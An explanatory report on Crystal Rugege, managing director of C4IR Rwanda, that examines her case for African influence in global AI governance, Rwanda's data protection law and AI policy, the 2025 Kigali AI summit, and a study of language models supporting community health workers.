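# Crystal Rugege on Africa's Voice in Global AI Governance

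## Who is Crystal Rugege, and in what role does she speak about AI?

Crystal Rugege is the managing director of the Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution (C4IR Rwanda) in Kigali, Rwanda's capital. The centre, a partnership between Rwanda's government and the World Economic Forum, works on policy for artificial intelligence (AI) and data. Rugege argues that Africa is underrepresented in the international discussion of AI governance, meaning the laws, standards, institutions and agreements that steer how people build and use AI. She wants African countries to help shape that governance.

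In 2000 Rwanda's government adopted Vision 2020, a strategy to turn the small, mostly agricultural country into a knowledge-based economy within twenty years. Rugege has spent most of her career on projects that grew out of that ambition.

### From IBM to Kigali

Rugege gave the fullest account of her career in October 2024, on a Brookings Institution podcast hosted by Landry Signé, a senior fellow at the Washington research organisation. Brookings published the transcript as Rugege and Signé (2024), *Advancing tech, innovation, and AI governance in Africa*. She started out more than twenty years earlier as a software engineer at IBM in Silicon Valley. A short biography, The Africa Soft Power Project's *Crystal Rugege*, adds that she developed business intelligence tools there, which help managers use company records to make decisions. She then took a master's degree at Carnegie Mellon University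 in the United States, concentrating on the overlap of technology, policy, business and society. In a note at the end of a 2008 student paper, she wrote that she meant to spend her career "using technology for sustainable development in Africa."

In 2007, a conference in Kigali endorsed five African centres of excellence for computing and communications skills, and Rwanda invited Carnegie Mellon to run one of them. The university hired Rugege in 2009 to set it up. She moved to Rwanda in 2011, and the first class of about 22 students began in August 2012. By the time she spoke to Signé, the campus had nearly 600 graduates from about 30 countries, and Mastercard Foundation funding would let it enrol up to 200 students a year.

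Rugege remembers starting with a one-page memorandum between the government and the university and having to work out the rest. The job was more administration than research. In 2020 she left to do much the same thing for AI policy.

### What C4IR Rwanda is

The World Economic Forum uses "Fourth Industrial Revolution" to describe the current wave of technology, in which computing merges with biology and the physical world. It launched a network of centres under that name in 2017. Rwanda signed up in January 2020 and formally opened its centre on 31 March 2022, according to the Forum's *C4IR Rwanda*. In 2024 Rugege counted 19 centres worldwide and said hers was the only one in Africa.

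C4IR Rwanda advises and tests but does not legislate. Its staff bring together officials, companies, academics and civil society groups to work on a draft rule or a new tool, try it out in Rwanda, and revise it. The World Economic Forum's announcement of the centre's opening, *Rwanda Launches Centre for Fourth Industrial Revolution, Joins Global Network* (2022), describes an early case. The healthcare company Babylon was piloting an AI triage system in call centres that handled over 4,000 consultations a day. The system helps nurses ask callers the right questions and choose where to send them. The pilot adopted a framework for medical chatbots that the Forum had already written.

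Paula Ingabire, Rwanda's minister of ICT (information and communication technology) and innovation, called the centre a "do-tank" in The New Times' *Rwanda launches Center for Fourth Industrial Revolution*. Her model was an earlier draft drone policy that had allowed the delivery company Zipline to start flying in Rwanda.

The Forum names Ingabire's ministry as the centre's host institution. Rugege told Signé that the partners had left the agreement loose, partly so that each centre could follow its own country's priorities. The first priority was a review of the draft data protection law, which the minister requested soon after the centre began work. From outside, the government appears to set the agenda, while the Forum contributes its name, contacts and templates.

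The centre's funding is harder to trace, as the Forum's page on it gives no budget. The Gates Foundation supports one of its main health projects, which tests whether AI language models can help community health workers decide which patients to refer. In April 2025 the foundation and the ministry agreed to create a Rwanda AI Scaling Hub, hosted by C4IR Rwanda and meant to move AI tools from trials into wide use, according to PC Tech Magazine's *Rwanda, Gates Foundation Sign MoU to Establish an AI Scaling Hub* (2025). By June 2026 the hub had backing of about 25 billion Rwandan francs, according to The New Times' *Govt to set up National Artificial Intelligence Agency*. C4IR Rwanda's job notice *Head, Strategic Partnerships & Resource Mobilization* sought someone to raise more money for the hub from donors, development finance institutions, companies and philanthropies. That person would report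 to the managing director, which makes Rugege answerable for the fundraising too.

### The 2024 strategy

The centre's first strategy ran for three years from 2020 and dealt mostly with the laws and policies Rwanda needed to use AI for national goals. The second, launched in 2024, runs for five years and has three priorities, each of which Rugege described to Signé.

One is an AI innovation lab to build and pilot uses of AI that serve the public, mainly in health and agriculture. She also mentioned conferences and exhibitions, which are among the fastest-growing parts of Rwanda's economy. To supply the lab with data, the centre is negotiating with ministries over how they will share theirs, and is assembling data sets good enough for the lab to use.

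Another is talent. Rwanda already trains coders and data scientists, and Rugege wanted to connect them with Africans who work on AI at companies such as Google and Microsoft or at universities abroad. Many had told her they wanted to work on problems in the communities they came from. The centre planned a platform where they could sign up to mentor people on the continent, do research with them or start businesses.

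The remaining priority is to raise Africa's "thought leadership" on AI and global governance. While discussing it, Rugege said that Africa is often underrepresented, and she gave this as the reason for holding the Global AI Summit on Africa in Kigali in April 2025. The other two priorities concern building things and training people. Even the summit, the main product of the governance priority, took the African workforce as its theme.

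It is unclear how much of this plan will stay with the centre, because Rwanda's cabinet approved a National Artificial Intelligence Agency in June 2026. In The New Times' *Inside the newly approved National AI Agency*, Ingabire insisted that the agency is "not replacing" C4IR. She said the centre deals with policy, regulatory experiments and coordination, while the agency puts AI into use at scale. But the agency's mandate also covers skills, research, ethics and safety, and international engagement, which overlap with all three of the priorities from 2024. Staff have also begun to move. On 27 October 2026 President Paul Kagame appointed three senior officials to the agency, one of whom allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026) identifies as the former director of the AI Scaling Hub. Rugege was not among them, and the World Economic Forum's *Crystal Rugege* still lists her as managing director of the centre.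 C4IR Rwanda formally keeps its role in policy, but Ingabire did not say whether it also keeps the lab and the talent programme.

### Reading her as an official

Rugege speaks as the head of a public body, not as an independent critic or safety researcher. Her claim that Africa is underrepresented may well be true, but she made it while presenting a strategy that includes fixing that problem among her institution's tasks, and while inviting listeners to an event the institution was organising.

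The same position gives her knowledge that an outside commentator would lack. She has consulted banks, telecoms companies and small businesses on a data law, and she has overseen the development of a translation model so that health workers can question an AI system in Kinyarwanda, Rwanda's national language. She is also fairly open about weaknesses. She told Signé that AI adoption in Rwanda "is still quite low", and although about 97% of the population has access to broadband, she thought much remained to be done before people used it fully.

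Rugege does not criticise the Rwandan government or the Forum in any of her recorded statements. When a reporter asked her about the summit for The New Times' *Over 1000 global leaders to gather in Kigali for Global AI Summit*, she said, as a minister could have, that hosting it underscored "Rwanda's leadership and vision". Her silence on issues such as state surveillance is weak evidence of what she thinks about them, because someone in her post would have reason to keep quiet whatever her views.

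Praise from the centre's partners also calls for some caution. *Assessment of Rwanda's Potential in AI and Innovation* (2026), from the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP), lists C4IR Rwanda among the institutions that give the country a solid base for responsible AI. That may be right, but UNDP planned a partnership with the centre in 2022, and Rugege's biography lists a seat on the advisory board of a UNDP initiative. She also sits on the board of I&M Bank Rwanda and advises Andela, a company that connects African software developers with employers. The biography is undated, so some of these roles may have changed.

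### Terms

Rugege seldom defines her terms, and people in this debate often use the same terms to mean different things. Rwanda's 2021 data protection law is an example of AI governance as defined above, because it binds the banks and telecoms companies whose customer records might one day train an AI system.

AI safety is work to prevent harm from AI systems. One example is checking a medical model's advice against the decisions of Rwandan doctors before a health worker relies on it. People disagree about which harms should come first. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety*, a paper in which Rugege had no recorded part, covers a broad range of harms, including deepfakes that threaten elections, unreliable tools trained on Western data, and lost jobs in outsourcing. Other researchers use the term mainly for dangers from the most advanced systems.

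Frontier risk comes from what the most capable models can do. For example, a model might help an amateur make a biological weapon. Deployment risk comes from how and where people use a system, even a modest one. A translation model might drop the word "not" from a patient's description of her symptoms, leading a health worker to send her home. The same system can pose both risks.

The Global South is a loose name for the lower- and middle-income countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Pacific. It includes both Rwanda and the much richer Brazil, which is a reason to be careful with claims about what "the Global South" wants.

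Data sovereignty means a country's or community's control over data about its people, including who may use it and under whose law. Rwanda would exercise it by deciding which foreign companies may train models on its hospital records, wherever those records are stored. On the economic side, Rugege's colleague Alain Ndayishimiye said in *Inside Rwanda's Centre for Fourth Industrial Revolution*, from Rwanda's Ministry of ICT and Innovation, that if a company like Facebook makes money by improving its algorithms in Rwanda, "we should be able to benefit from that."

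### What she has said, and where

Her public record on AI is small, and she does not appear to have published an op-ed or research paper of her own on AI governance. The Rugege and Signé interview, dated 16 October 2024, is her only long statement available as a full transcript. The transcript has errors, such as "I can contribute 1.2 trillion" to Africa's economy, where she clearly said "AI". Near the end, Signé uses "AGI" to mean Brookings' Africa Growth Initiative, not artificial general intelligence, so the passage is not evidence of a view on very advanced AI.

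Her other statements are shorter. For the opening in March 2022, the World Economic Forum printed her prepared statement about using the centre "as a catalyst for Africa" to lead in shaping a more inclusive technological revolution. The rest are quotations in the Rwandan press from around the 2025 summit. In the March interview with The New Times, she said that Africa is "not just a consumer" in the global AI economy. She presented the summit's declaration at its close, and The New Times' *What the Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence means* quotes her on the declaration's principles, including sovereignty, and on its plan for a $60 billion fund. Because she was reading out commitments that others had agreed to, these last quotations are weaker evidence of her own priorities than an answer she gave freely.

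Reporters selected and shortened these quotations, and the numbers around them need checking. Before the summit, The New Times attributed to C4IR an estimate that AI would add $2.9 trillion to the African economy by 2030. Days later, the newspaper's *Africa must not be left behind, Kagame tells AI summit* cited an estimate that AI would raise Africa's annual output by 3 percent, to $2.9 trillion. These look like two versions of one figure, but in the second, AI would contribute about $84 billion, roughly a thirty-fourth of the amount in the first.

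The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a survey of the evidence on advanced AI, also lists Rugege among its contributors as Rwanda's nominee to its advisory panel. The panel advised on the text, which had about a hundred contributors, so we can't safely attribute any particular sentence to her.

It is easy to mistake other people's remarks at the summit for Rugege's. Kagame warned that Africa "can't afford to be left behind." Lerato Mataboge, the African Union's commissioner for infrastructure and energy, made the plainest demand for a part in "defining the rules that will govern AI." In the same article, Rugege herself talks about young people and the skills, investment and policies they would need.

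## Why does she say Africa must help to shape AI governance?

Rugege has never set out her case for African influence step by step. The parts of it come from two conversations in autumn 2024, both moderated by Landry Signé. One is the Brookings interview, Rugege and Signé. The other is a panel in New York on 24 September, for which the World Economic Forum published a transcript. Put in order, her remarks make this argument:

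1. Africa is "often underrepresented in the global fora" on AI governance.
2. Africans will be "the world's future digital workforce."
3. Africa has one-third of the natural resources that the AI supply chain requires.
4. AI could add a great deal to Africa's economy by 2030, but only if governments, companies and donors act.
5. Africa should therefore help to shape the course that AI takes.

Rugege's conclusion is vague. She spoke of "the consequential role that Africa can play in shaping the trajectory of AI" and gave productivity and innovation in Africa as the purpose, but she did not name a treaty, a standards body or a rule that she wanted to change.

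The argument also mixes a claim about fairness with a claim about leverage. The fairness claim, that people should have a say in rules that affect them, needs only the first premise and would apply equally to a small country with no minerals and an ageing population. But it does not determine how many seats Africa should have, and it gives powerful states no selfish reason to offer any. The leverage claim is that other countries need Africa's workers and minerals, so they would be unwise to ignore the continent. That gives them a selfish reason to include Africa, provided the figures are right and African governments can act on them together.

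Rugege's argument rests mostly on Africa's leverage. She told the New York panel that inclusive AI was "not just making sure that people are not left behind" but a business opportunity, because 40% of the world's young people would be African by 2040. This was a sensible way to put it, since her fellow panellists included executives from Meta and Salesforce, but it makes much of her case depend on numbers.

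### Workers and minerals

Her claim about Africa's workforce has grown stronger. In October 2024 she said Africa had the "largest growing workforce". At the Kigali summit in April 2025, BB Kigali FM quoted her as saying that Africa would have "the world's youngest and largest workforce" by 2035. The summit programme, C4IR Rwanda's *Global AI Summit on Africa 2025* (2025), said Africa's workforce was already the largest. Both claims that it is or will be the largest are wrong, because Asia has far more workers and still will in 2035.

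*Why young people will shape Africa's AI future* (2025), a World Economic Forum article about the summit, states more carefully that by 2035, more young people will join the workforce each year in Africa than in the rest of the world combined. This counts only new entrants, so Africa's total workforce could still be smaller than the rest of the world's.

New workers also do not automatically become digital workers. Jane Munga (2026) reports in *Another Commission for Global AI Governance. How Can It Deliver for Africa?* that 36% of Africans use the internet and that 53% of people in sub-Saharan Africa have electricity. Rugege acknowledges this problem, and told Signé that little was possible "if we're in the dark and we're disconnected." She says less about whether demand for digital workers will keep growing, as her prediction assumes. Munga lists disruption of labour markets among the risks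 of AI. If AI systems do much of the digital work, a large supply of young coders and data workers will be worth less to foreign employers.

The mineral figure is harder to check because Rugege named neither the resources nor a source. It may be a version of a common estimate that Africa holds about 30% of the world's mineral reserves. That estimate covers all minerals, not just those used in chips, batteries and data centres. Africa's share of those varies widely. The Democratic Republic of Congo mines most of the world's cobalt, while China produces nearly all of the world's gallium. "One-third" is therefore a poor guide to what any buyer would lose if African suppliers refused to sell.

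### From assets to bargaining power

A country can bargain with its minerals only if it can withhold them or raise their price, and if its buyers have no other supplier. To do this as a continent, African governments that compete for the same investors would have to agree with each other. A young workforce is even harder to use as leverage, because a company that dislikes the terms in Nairobi can hire in Manila.

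Young Africans may have more influence as customers. Companies adapt to the rules of a market they depend on, which is how the European Union influences products sold elsewhere. To have similar influence, African countries would need common rules and more spending power.

According to Munga, Africa has less than 1% of the world's data centre capacity, and only 5% of its AI specialists can get the computing power they need. This matters because a government whose hospitals run on rented foreign systems will find it hard to reject the supplier's terms. Owning data centres will not, however, lead other countries to give Africa a say in AI governance.

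Rugege does not mention Africa's 54 votes in the 193-member United Nations General Assembly. These votes may be the continent's most usable asset, because the Assembly has created some of the newest bodies on AI governance. African countries can use their votes without having minerals or chips, but they must act together.

### The two economic estimates

Rugege told Signé that AI could contribute $1.2 trillion to Africa's economy by 2030. She gave no source, but the number matches one in a 2017 study by the accounting firm PwC, which estimated that AI would add $15.7 trillion to the world economy. PwC's $1.2 trillion covers Africa, Oceania and the less developed Asian markets together. If her figure came from this study, Africa's share is smaller than she said.

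Six months later, she told the Kigali summit that AI could unlock $2.9 trillion by 2030, lift 11 million Africans out of poverty and create 500,000 jobs a year, according to CIPESA's *Why It's Not Yet Uhuru for Artificial Intelligence in Africa*. CIPESA is a Ugandan organisation that works on internet policy, and "uhuru" is Swahili for freedom. MEA Tech Watch's *AI to Drive $2.9 Trillion for Africa by 2030* (2025) attributes the same three numbers to Yves Iradukunda, the permanent secretary of Rwanda's ICT ministry. None of the coverage cites a study for them, so the increase from the earlier figure seems to reflect a change of source rather than a finding that prospects had more than doubled.

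The two versions of the larger figure in the press also suggest that someone mistook the size of Africa's whole economy for the gain from AI. Other estimates are far lower. The New Times cited a Google report that put the gain for sub-Saharan Africa at $30 billion by 2030. The African Development Bank projected up to $1 trillion in extra output by 2035, according to News Ghana's *Africa’s US$60 Billion AI Dream Confronts Governance Reality* (2026). These estimates cover different regions and years, so they can't show which number is right, but the claim of $2.9 trillion by 2030 needs much better support than it has.

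CIPESA reports a different criticism, about the conditions for the gain rather than the arithmetic. On the eve of the summit, speakers at an independent webinar objected to the "ambitious prediction" because African countries had not made AI policy inclusively or invested in a workforce fit for the AI age. Rugege made much the same point about conditions when she told the summit that the gain "will not happen by chance" and would take bold leadership, but she and the critics disagree over whether governments are providing that leadership.

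Even if the estimate is correct, Rugege's fourth premise is a good reason to invest in Africa but only weak support for its claim to a seat in Geneva. Power lines, schools and cheap internet access depend mainly on domestic budgets and investors. She does not explain how much of the gain Africa would lose if only foreigners wrote the international rules.

### The Kigali summit

The Global AI Summit on Africa, on 3 and 4 April 2025, was her main attempt to act on this argument. She had told Signé that it would bring together heads of state, ministers and company leaders, and let about 100 African AI companies pitch to investors. In March 2025 she told The New Times that the goal was "to move beyond discussion and deliver concrete commitments".

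Accounts of the attendance differ. Chinasa Okolo reports almost 2,000 delegates in *AI is not Africa's savior* (2025), and CIPESA reports 2,000 from 97 countries. The New Times and the World Economic Forum report over 1,000, but they may have repeated the forecast made before the event, which gave the same figure.

The main product was the Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence. C4IR Rwanda worked on it with Smart Africa, an alliance of African governments for digital development, and the Kenyan technology firm Qhala, according to Techarena's *Global AI Summit Launches Africa’s AI Declaration and $60B Innovation Fund* (2025). Techarena reports 54 signatories. The list in AI Expo Africa's *Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) has 52 states, plus the African Union and Smart Africa, but Okolo counts 49 states.

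Tanzania and the Democratic Republic of Congo are not on the list. Congo has most of the cobalt, so its absence from the agreement matters for the mineral argument. It was in conflict with the summit's host at the time.

The declaration's signatories promised common data sets, regional data centres, AI education and an "Africa-first" approach to government purchasing. They also endorsed an African AI Scientific Panel to study risks and benefits on the continent. Their governance commitments concern national policies, shared lessons and data flows between African countries. No commitment deals with African seats in global institutions, although Rugege had given underrepresentation as the reason for holding the summit. The declaration may still improve representation indirectly, since governments that have agreed on priorities can negotiate together.

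The proposed $60 billion Africa AI Fund drew the most attention. Under the declaration, the fund "will be established" with public, private and philanthropic money. Rugege was more cautious, and The New Times paraphrased her as speaking of "ambitions to raise" it. The sum is about 300 times what African startups had raised for AI over two years, which News Ghana put at about $200 million. More than 20 African countries were in debt distress or at high risk of it, and the signatories did not agree on a formula for who would pay.

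Okolo, a computer scientist who attended, called the summit a milestone for African perspectives but objected to its "technosolutionism", the belief that technology can solve social problems. At a session sponsored by Google and others, she found a report describing AI as "the Only Way to Transform Critical Sectors" in the region. She pointed out that technology companies profit when governments believe this. She also noticed that major European and North American development agencies were missing, which she attributed to Rwanda's conflict with Congo. Their absence was a practical problem as well as a political one because the summit needed donors.

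Menzi Ndhlovu, a risk analyst in Cape Town, asked in African Business' *Africa forges own AI path at Kigali summit* whether the continent could focus on AI while it still lacked basic telephone and electricity networks. Okolo's partly encouraging answer to this kind of objection is that money governments spend on power and internet access for AI would still be useful if the excitement about AI faded.

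At the close of the summit, Rugege said she wanted delegates to report at the next meeting on infrastructure built, partnerships formed and enterprises expanded. The partnerships came first, including the Gates Foundation's agreement on the AI Scaling Hub. The African company Cassava Technologies planned to install Nvidia computing equipment in South Africa by June 2025 and then in four other countries, but it had announced that deal shortly before the summit.

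The fund has made little progress so far. News Ghana described it as "largely on paper" in January 2026, and Munga wrote in late July that it was "yet to take off". Other institutions have smaller plans. In February 2026 the African Development Bank and UNDP launched a plan to mobilise up to $10 billion by 2035, according to eTrade for all's *African Development Bank, UNDP and partners launch the AI 10 Billion Initiative* (2026). Members of the East African Community have committed to a regional AI fund, iAfrica reports. These are also promises, though a regional group may find it easier to agree on contributions than 52 states would.

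The Africa AI Council has made more progress. Rugege had called it a "pivotal initiative" for shaping Africa's AI future collaboratively. Smart Africa's steering committee endorsed it at the summit, but according to News Ghana, its structure and authority were still unclear by mid-January 2026. In July, Kagame told an audience in Geneva that Smart Africa's board, which he chairs, had established the council the year before. That makes it a formal body, but there is little public evidence of what it has done.

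### Seats gained since 2024

Rugege based her claim that Africa is underrepresented on her own experience of international meetings. Africa's formal position has improved since then. In February 2026 the UN General Assembly appointed 40 experts to its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Three of them lead laboratories at public universities in Burkina Faso, Uganda and South Africa, according to IDRC's *AI for Development research partners appointed to the UN’s new expert panel* (2026). IDRC, a Canadian research funder, was writing about its own partners, so the African total may be higher. The panel can inform governments by reviewing evidence on AI's opportunities, risks and effects, but it does not prescribe policy.

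In July 2026 the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for digital technology, launched a separate AI for Good Global Commission, and Kagame became co-chair. *Africa Takes Eight Seats on New AI for Good Global Commission* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that Africans took eight seats. The commission has 40 members, so Africa holds a fifth of the seats, roughly its share of the world's population, and it would be hard to call it underrepresented there. But Munga is wary of what such bodies achieve. The commission's predecessor made more than seventy recommendations on internet access over fifteen years, and its target of getting everyone online remains unmet.

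The same month, governments and other groups met in Geneva for the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Linda Bonyo, founder of the Kenyan organisation Lawyers Hub, complained there that more than half of the world's conversations on AI governance take place in Geneva, while Africans who try to attend face some of the highest visa refusal rates. Muriithi, who attended as a fellow from Kenya, reports her complaint in *The Future of AI Is Being Written. Is Africa Holding the Pen?* but gives no refusal figures. If Bonyo is right, giving seats to presidents and professors does not solve the problem, because the people most likely to miss the meeting are lawyers, activists and startup founders.

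African attendance was also thin at the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026. Nalwoga (2026) reports in *India AI Impact Summit* that two African heads of state went and 11 African countries endorsed the final document. She blames poor consultation or an agenda that did not fit African priorities, but she also mentions tight travel budgets and weak coordination. Governments choose whom to send and what to sign, so some of the shortfall is within African governments' control. Rwanda, for example, sent a minister and had co-chaired a working group.

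### What exclusion would cost

Rugege says little about how exclusion harms Africans. She told the New York panel that Africa was "often left out" of conversations about AI or was "an afterthought", but she gave no example of a rule that had harmed Africans because they were left out. Her closest example was the lack of AI in African languages, which she called "a missed opportunity" to serve a young population. That gap comes from too little investment in data, and a seat on a UN panel would not close it.

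Others give more specific reasons than Rugege does. Nalwoga argues that marginalisation could make it harder for African countries to benefit from AI while protecting their citizens. Scholars and lawyers at a Nairobi forum in November 2026 warned that inequality would deepen if countries had no part in shaping the rules, according to allAfrica's *Nairobi Forum Puts Africa's Voice At Centre of Global Ai Governance Debate* (2026). The Kenyan ambassador Philip Thigo described systems that create dependency and take African data while the profits go elsewhere, in Digital Watch's *Toward Collective Action* (2026). Rugege may agree, but she has not made these arguments in her recorded remarks.

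Thigo's warning is the most concrete of these, and it shows why international rules could matter even to a country that governs itself well. A single government can regulate how a foreign company collects data on its territory, but it has much less control over where that company builds its models and books its profits. Taking part in international negotiations would help only if African governments made a common demand on that point. Sandra Tombe (2026), in *Priorities for Africa*, argues that global governance will not be enough, and that African states also need stronger regional and national responses.

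## What rules, data and skills does she think African countries need?

Rugege has said more about what African governments should do at home than about what they should demand abroad. She has spoken in most detail about Rwanda's 2021 data protection law and 2023 AI policy, both of which C4IR helped prepare. The law binds companies and public bodies, while the policy mostly sets out what the government hopes to do. Rugege thought at the time that AI needed little more than a policy of this kind.

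### The data protection law

Rugege says in Rugege and Signé that Rwanda began drafting the law in mid-2019, after ratifying the Malabo Convention, the African Union's treaty on cybersecurity and personal data. C4IR reviewed the draft about a year later and found that people did not fully understand how it would affect different groups. It consulted businesses, including cloud providers based outside Rwanda.

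Rugege did not want Rwanda simply to copy the obvious model, the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), because "our economy and society is really structured completely differently". She said a small firm might struggle to comply, and it was unclear what consent should mean when part of the population is not digitally literate.

When a farmer applies for a loan on her mobile phone, the lender may ask for her call records and past payments so that a computer model can judge whether she will repay. She presses a key to agree. To make a real choice, she would need to know what the lender will do with her records, how long it will keep them and whether she can change her mind. A written notice won't help her if she can't read it. Even if someone reads it to her in Kinyarwanda, she might not know what a credit-scoring model is. She might also have no other way to borrow.

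Rwanda's law, as passed in October 2021, defines consent much as the GDPR does. Consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. A borrower can give it orally and withdraw it later, and the lender must be able to prove that she gave it. Oral consent helps farmers who can't read, but the GDPR also allows it, so on this point Rwanda's law departs less from the European model than Rugege's account might suggest. Neither law specifies how a lender should explain a scoring model to someone who has never used a computer. That depends on the regulator's guidance and how much effort the lender makes.

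Small firms got two years to prepare before enforcement began in 2023. They still have to register with the regulator if they handle personal data, and registering is a burden for a business with no legal staff. Rugege called for a law that was "citizen-centered as well as innovation friendly". She did not say which clauses C4IR's consultations had changed.

### Why she wanted lighter rules for AI

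Rugege argued that AI adoption in Rwanda was still low and that "strong governance instruments are not really appropriate". She added that Rwandans did not yet know enough about how AI would affect them. The government therefore wanted a policy that would encourage innovation, with enough guardrails to make AI safe, inclusive and responsible.

While adoption is low, a delay in writing rules will harm few people. Rules written before the effects are understood may also prohibit something useful and miss something dangerous. But not understanding the effects can be a reason for caution too, especially in a hospital or a welfare office, where a mistake may hurt someone before anyone has learned from it.

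C4IR's main job on the policy was to estimate what AI could do for the economy. It worked with the consulting firm McKinsey to list more than 30 possible uses in nine sectors. Rugege said this made the policy "less theoretical" and more useful to ministries and investors deciding what to adopt. Listing the most valuable uses is a sensible way to choose projects, but it doesn't identify the most dangerous ones, and she did not describe a matching study of harms.

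Paula Ingabire, the ICT minister, has since explained how regulation is meant to follow. At a February 2026 panel in India, transcribed in Digital Watch's *Building Trusted AI at Scale Cities Startups & Digital Sovereignty* (2026), she said Rwanda looks for the uses of AI with the greatest benefits and then writes rules for the risks of each. A lesson-planning tool for teachers would face different rules from a diagnostic tool for health workers. She contrasted this with an "abstract regulatory framework" that might miss the actual problems.

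The main objection is that rules written after adoption come too late. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described this problem in 1980. A government can easily change a technology while it is new, but doesn't yet know what harm it will do, and by the time the harm is clear, the technology is hard to change. Suppose a health ministry gives every rural health worker an AI assistant and later finds that it often misses a dangerous complication of pregnancy. By then some patients will have been harmed, and the ministry may have retrained its staff, dropped its paper forms and signed a long contract.

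Moses Mugisha argues in allAfrica's *Rwanda's Skills-First Path to Ai Governance* (2026) that a government can't write good rules for systems its officials don't understand. He thinks explicability is the hardest of the five ethical principles in Rwanda's policy to satisfy, because regulators have to know how an AI system works. He estimates that about 70% of the policy's substance concerns skills, and says this emphasis was deliberate. Officials who can't test a model have little choice but to copy foreign rules or trust the company selling the model.

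Rwanda has some binding protection in the meantime. Its data law applies to AI systems that use personal data, and researchers need approval from an ethics committee before they try an AI tool on patients.

This reply is convincing for pilots, which are small and easy to stop, but much less so once a ministry plans to use a tool nationwide. Rugege did not say what level of adoption would justify stronger rules. The government is working hard to raise adoption, and if it succeeds, her main reason for light regulation will no longer apply.

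### The National AI Agency

The agency that Rwanda's cabinet approved in June 2026 could write and enforce those stronger rules, but its purpose is much wider. According to allAfrica, the cabinet wants it to accelerate the "development, innovation, adoption, investment, and governance" of AI. Its mandate includes safety, but allAfrica's report doesn't mention any power to license AI systems or withdraw them from use.

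The three officials Kagame appointed in October are responsible for operations, delivery, and strategy and partnerships, and none has safety in their title. The agency may give safety work to someone less senior, but for now its leadership looks better suited to deploying AI than to stopping a bad product. If one agency handles both deployment and safety checks, the people checking a system can learn from those who run it, but a safety official may have to tell a colleague to halt a project on which the agency will be judged.

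A New Times editorial, republished by allAfrica as *Rwanda's AI Agency Is Timely, but Delivery Will Matter Most* (2026), already shows that pressure in the Rwandan press. It welcomed the agency and agreed with Ingabire that being ready for AI is not enough. Rugege has no recorded view on the agency or its safety mandate.

### Who controls the data

Rugege was mostly concerned with putting data to use, under rules that Rwandans had chosen. In her interview with Signé, she talked about a law that fits Rwanda and about getting ministries to share data so that developers can build useful tools. She did not use the term "data sovereignty" or call for data localisation. C4IR was designing a system with the Rwanda Biomedical Centre, the government's health agency, to govern researchers' access to health data.

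Ingabire has been more explicit. She told the panel in India that Rwanda was building a national data hub and wanted data sovereignty "by design", with safeguards in place before a crisis. She also said foreign companies can't just train their systems on Rwandan data and "leave us with an application"; they must develop the product with Rwandans and teach them how it works. Whitehead (2026) reports in *'A Market, Not a Participant'* that Rwanda's prime minister, Justin Nsengiyumva, drew a similar distinction in September 2026 between countries that participate in the AI economy and those that merely serve as its market.

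Rwanda's 2021 law has a localisation rule, which requires organisations to store personal data in the country unless the regulator has authorised them to store it abroad. The GDPR limits transfers of data out of Europe but has no general localisation rule, so Rwanda's law departs further from the European model here than in its consent provisions. Rugege mentioned foreign cloud providers among the groups that C4IR consulted, but she has no recorded view on the localisation rule.

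Many specialists doubt that such rules give a country much control. In *Digital Sovereignty in Africa*, Soulé (2024) warns governments against equating localisation with sovereignty. Senegal moved government data from foreign servers to a national data centre in 2021, but the Chinese company Huawei built the centre and a Chinese loan paid for it. American law can also oblige a US company to hand over data wherever it is stored. If a Rwandan hospital uses an American cloud provider, its data may therefore be subject to American demands even if the server is in Kigali.

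African Business' *Building AI on African terms* argues on economic grounds against broad data localisation. Data is worth little until someone organises it and runs it through powerful computers, and foreign companies own most of those computers. A country that keeps its data at home without the means to process it may gain nothing, and may cut its own startups off from foreign data and services. The article makes an exception for sensitive government, security, health and election data. Soulé also favours storing election data locally, although she thinks many countries need more technical skill to make it work.

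There is a good case for this narrower approach. A leak of HIV test results would do far more damage than a leak of crop prices, and a small country can afford to protect some data sets better than others. Rwanda's rule covers all personal data, so its effect depends largely on how readily the regulator lets organisations store that data outside the country.

### AI for community health workers

Rugege's main example of local benefit is a project to help community health workers, who treat common illnesses in Rwanda's villages and decide which patients to send to a clinic. Rwanda has about 60,000 of these workers, and most have little formal medical training. The fixed series of questions they follow, on paper or on a phone, can miss an unusual illness.

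C4IR's translation model is meant to let them consult a large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, by speaking Kinyarwanda. C4IR developed the translation model with the Rwandan startup Digital Umuganda. Other partners include the Rwanda Biomedical Centre, the University of Birmingham, Rwanda's University of Global Health Equity and the international health charity PATH.

When Rugege described the project in 2024, the team was still comparing AI models with Rwandan clinicians. Rutunda, Williams and colleagues published the results in February 2026 in *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*. They had asked 101 health workers in four districts to record questions based on typical cases. Local nurses checked 7,143 recordings and kept 5,609. Fourteen general practitioners and six senior nurses then wrote answers, as did five AI models.

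Six experienced doctors graded the answers to about 500 of the questions on 11 measures, including accuracy, possible harm and knowledge of local conditions. In English, Google's Gemini-2 scored 4.56 out of 5 and OpenAI's GPT-4o 4.53. All five models beat the local clinicians, and Gemini-2 outscored the general practitioners by an average of 0.83 points. Four of the models scored an average of only 0.15 points lower in Kinyarwanda than in English. The fifth, a medical model called Meditron, produced unusable answers in that language.

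An AI answer in Kinyarwanda cost less than half a US cent, compared with $5.43 for a general practitioner's. The researchers think their consulting fees made the general practitioner figure too high, but the gap is so large that this hardly matters.

The quality scores need more caution. The graders seemed to prefer the models' long, structured answers, and clinicians lost many of their points for leaving things out. The clinicians were busy and earned a fixed fee per answer, so they had a reason to be brief. The study also tested only single written answers, so it did not show that a health worker would follow the advice or that a patient would recover sooner.

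GPT-4o, a general American model, translated questions much better than the local model the partners had built for the task, which complicates Rugege's account of the project. Digital Umuganda's model translated the first 2,784 questions, and linguists left only 586 of its translations, about a fifth, unchanged. The team then switched to GPT-4o for the rest, and the linguists left about 96% of those translations unchanged. Digital Umuganda's own staff worked on the study, which makes the finding more credible.

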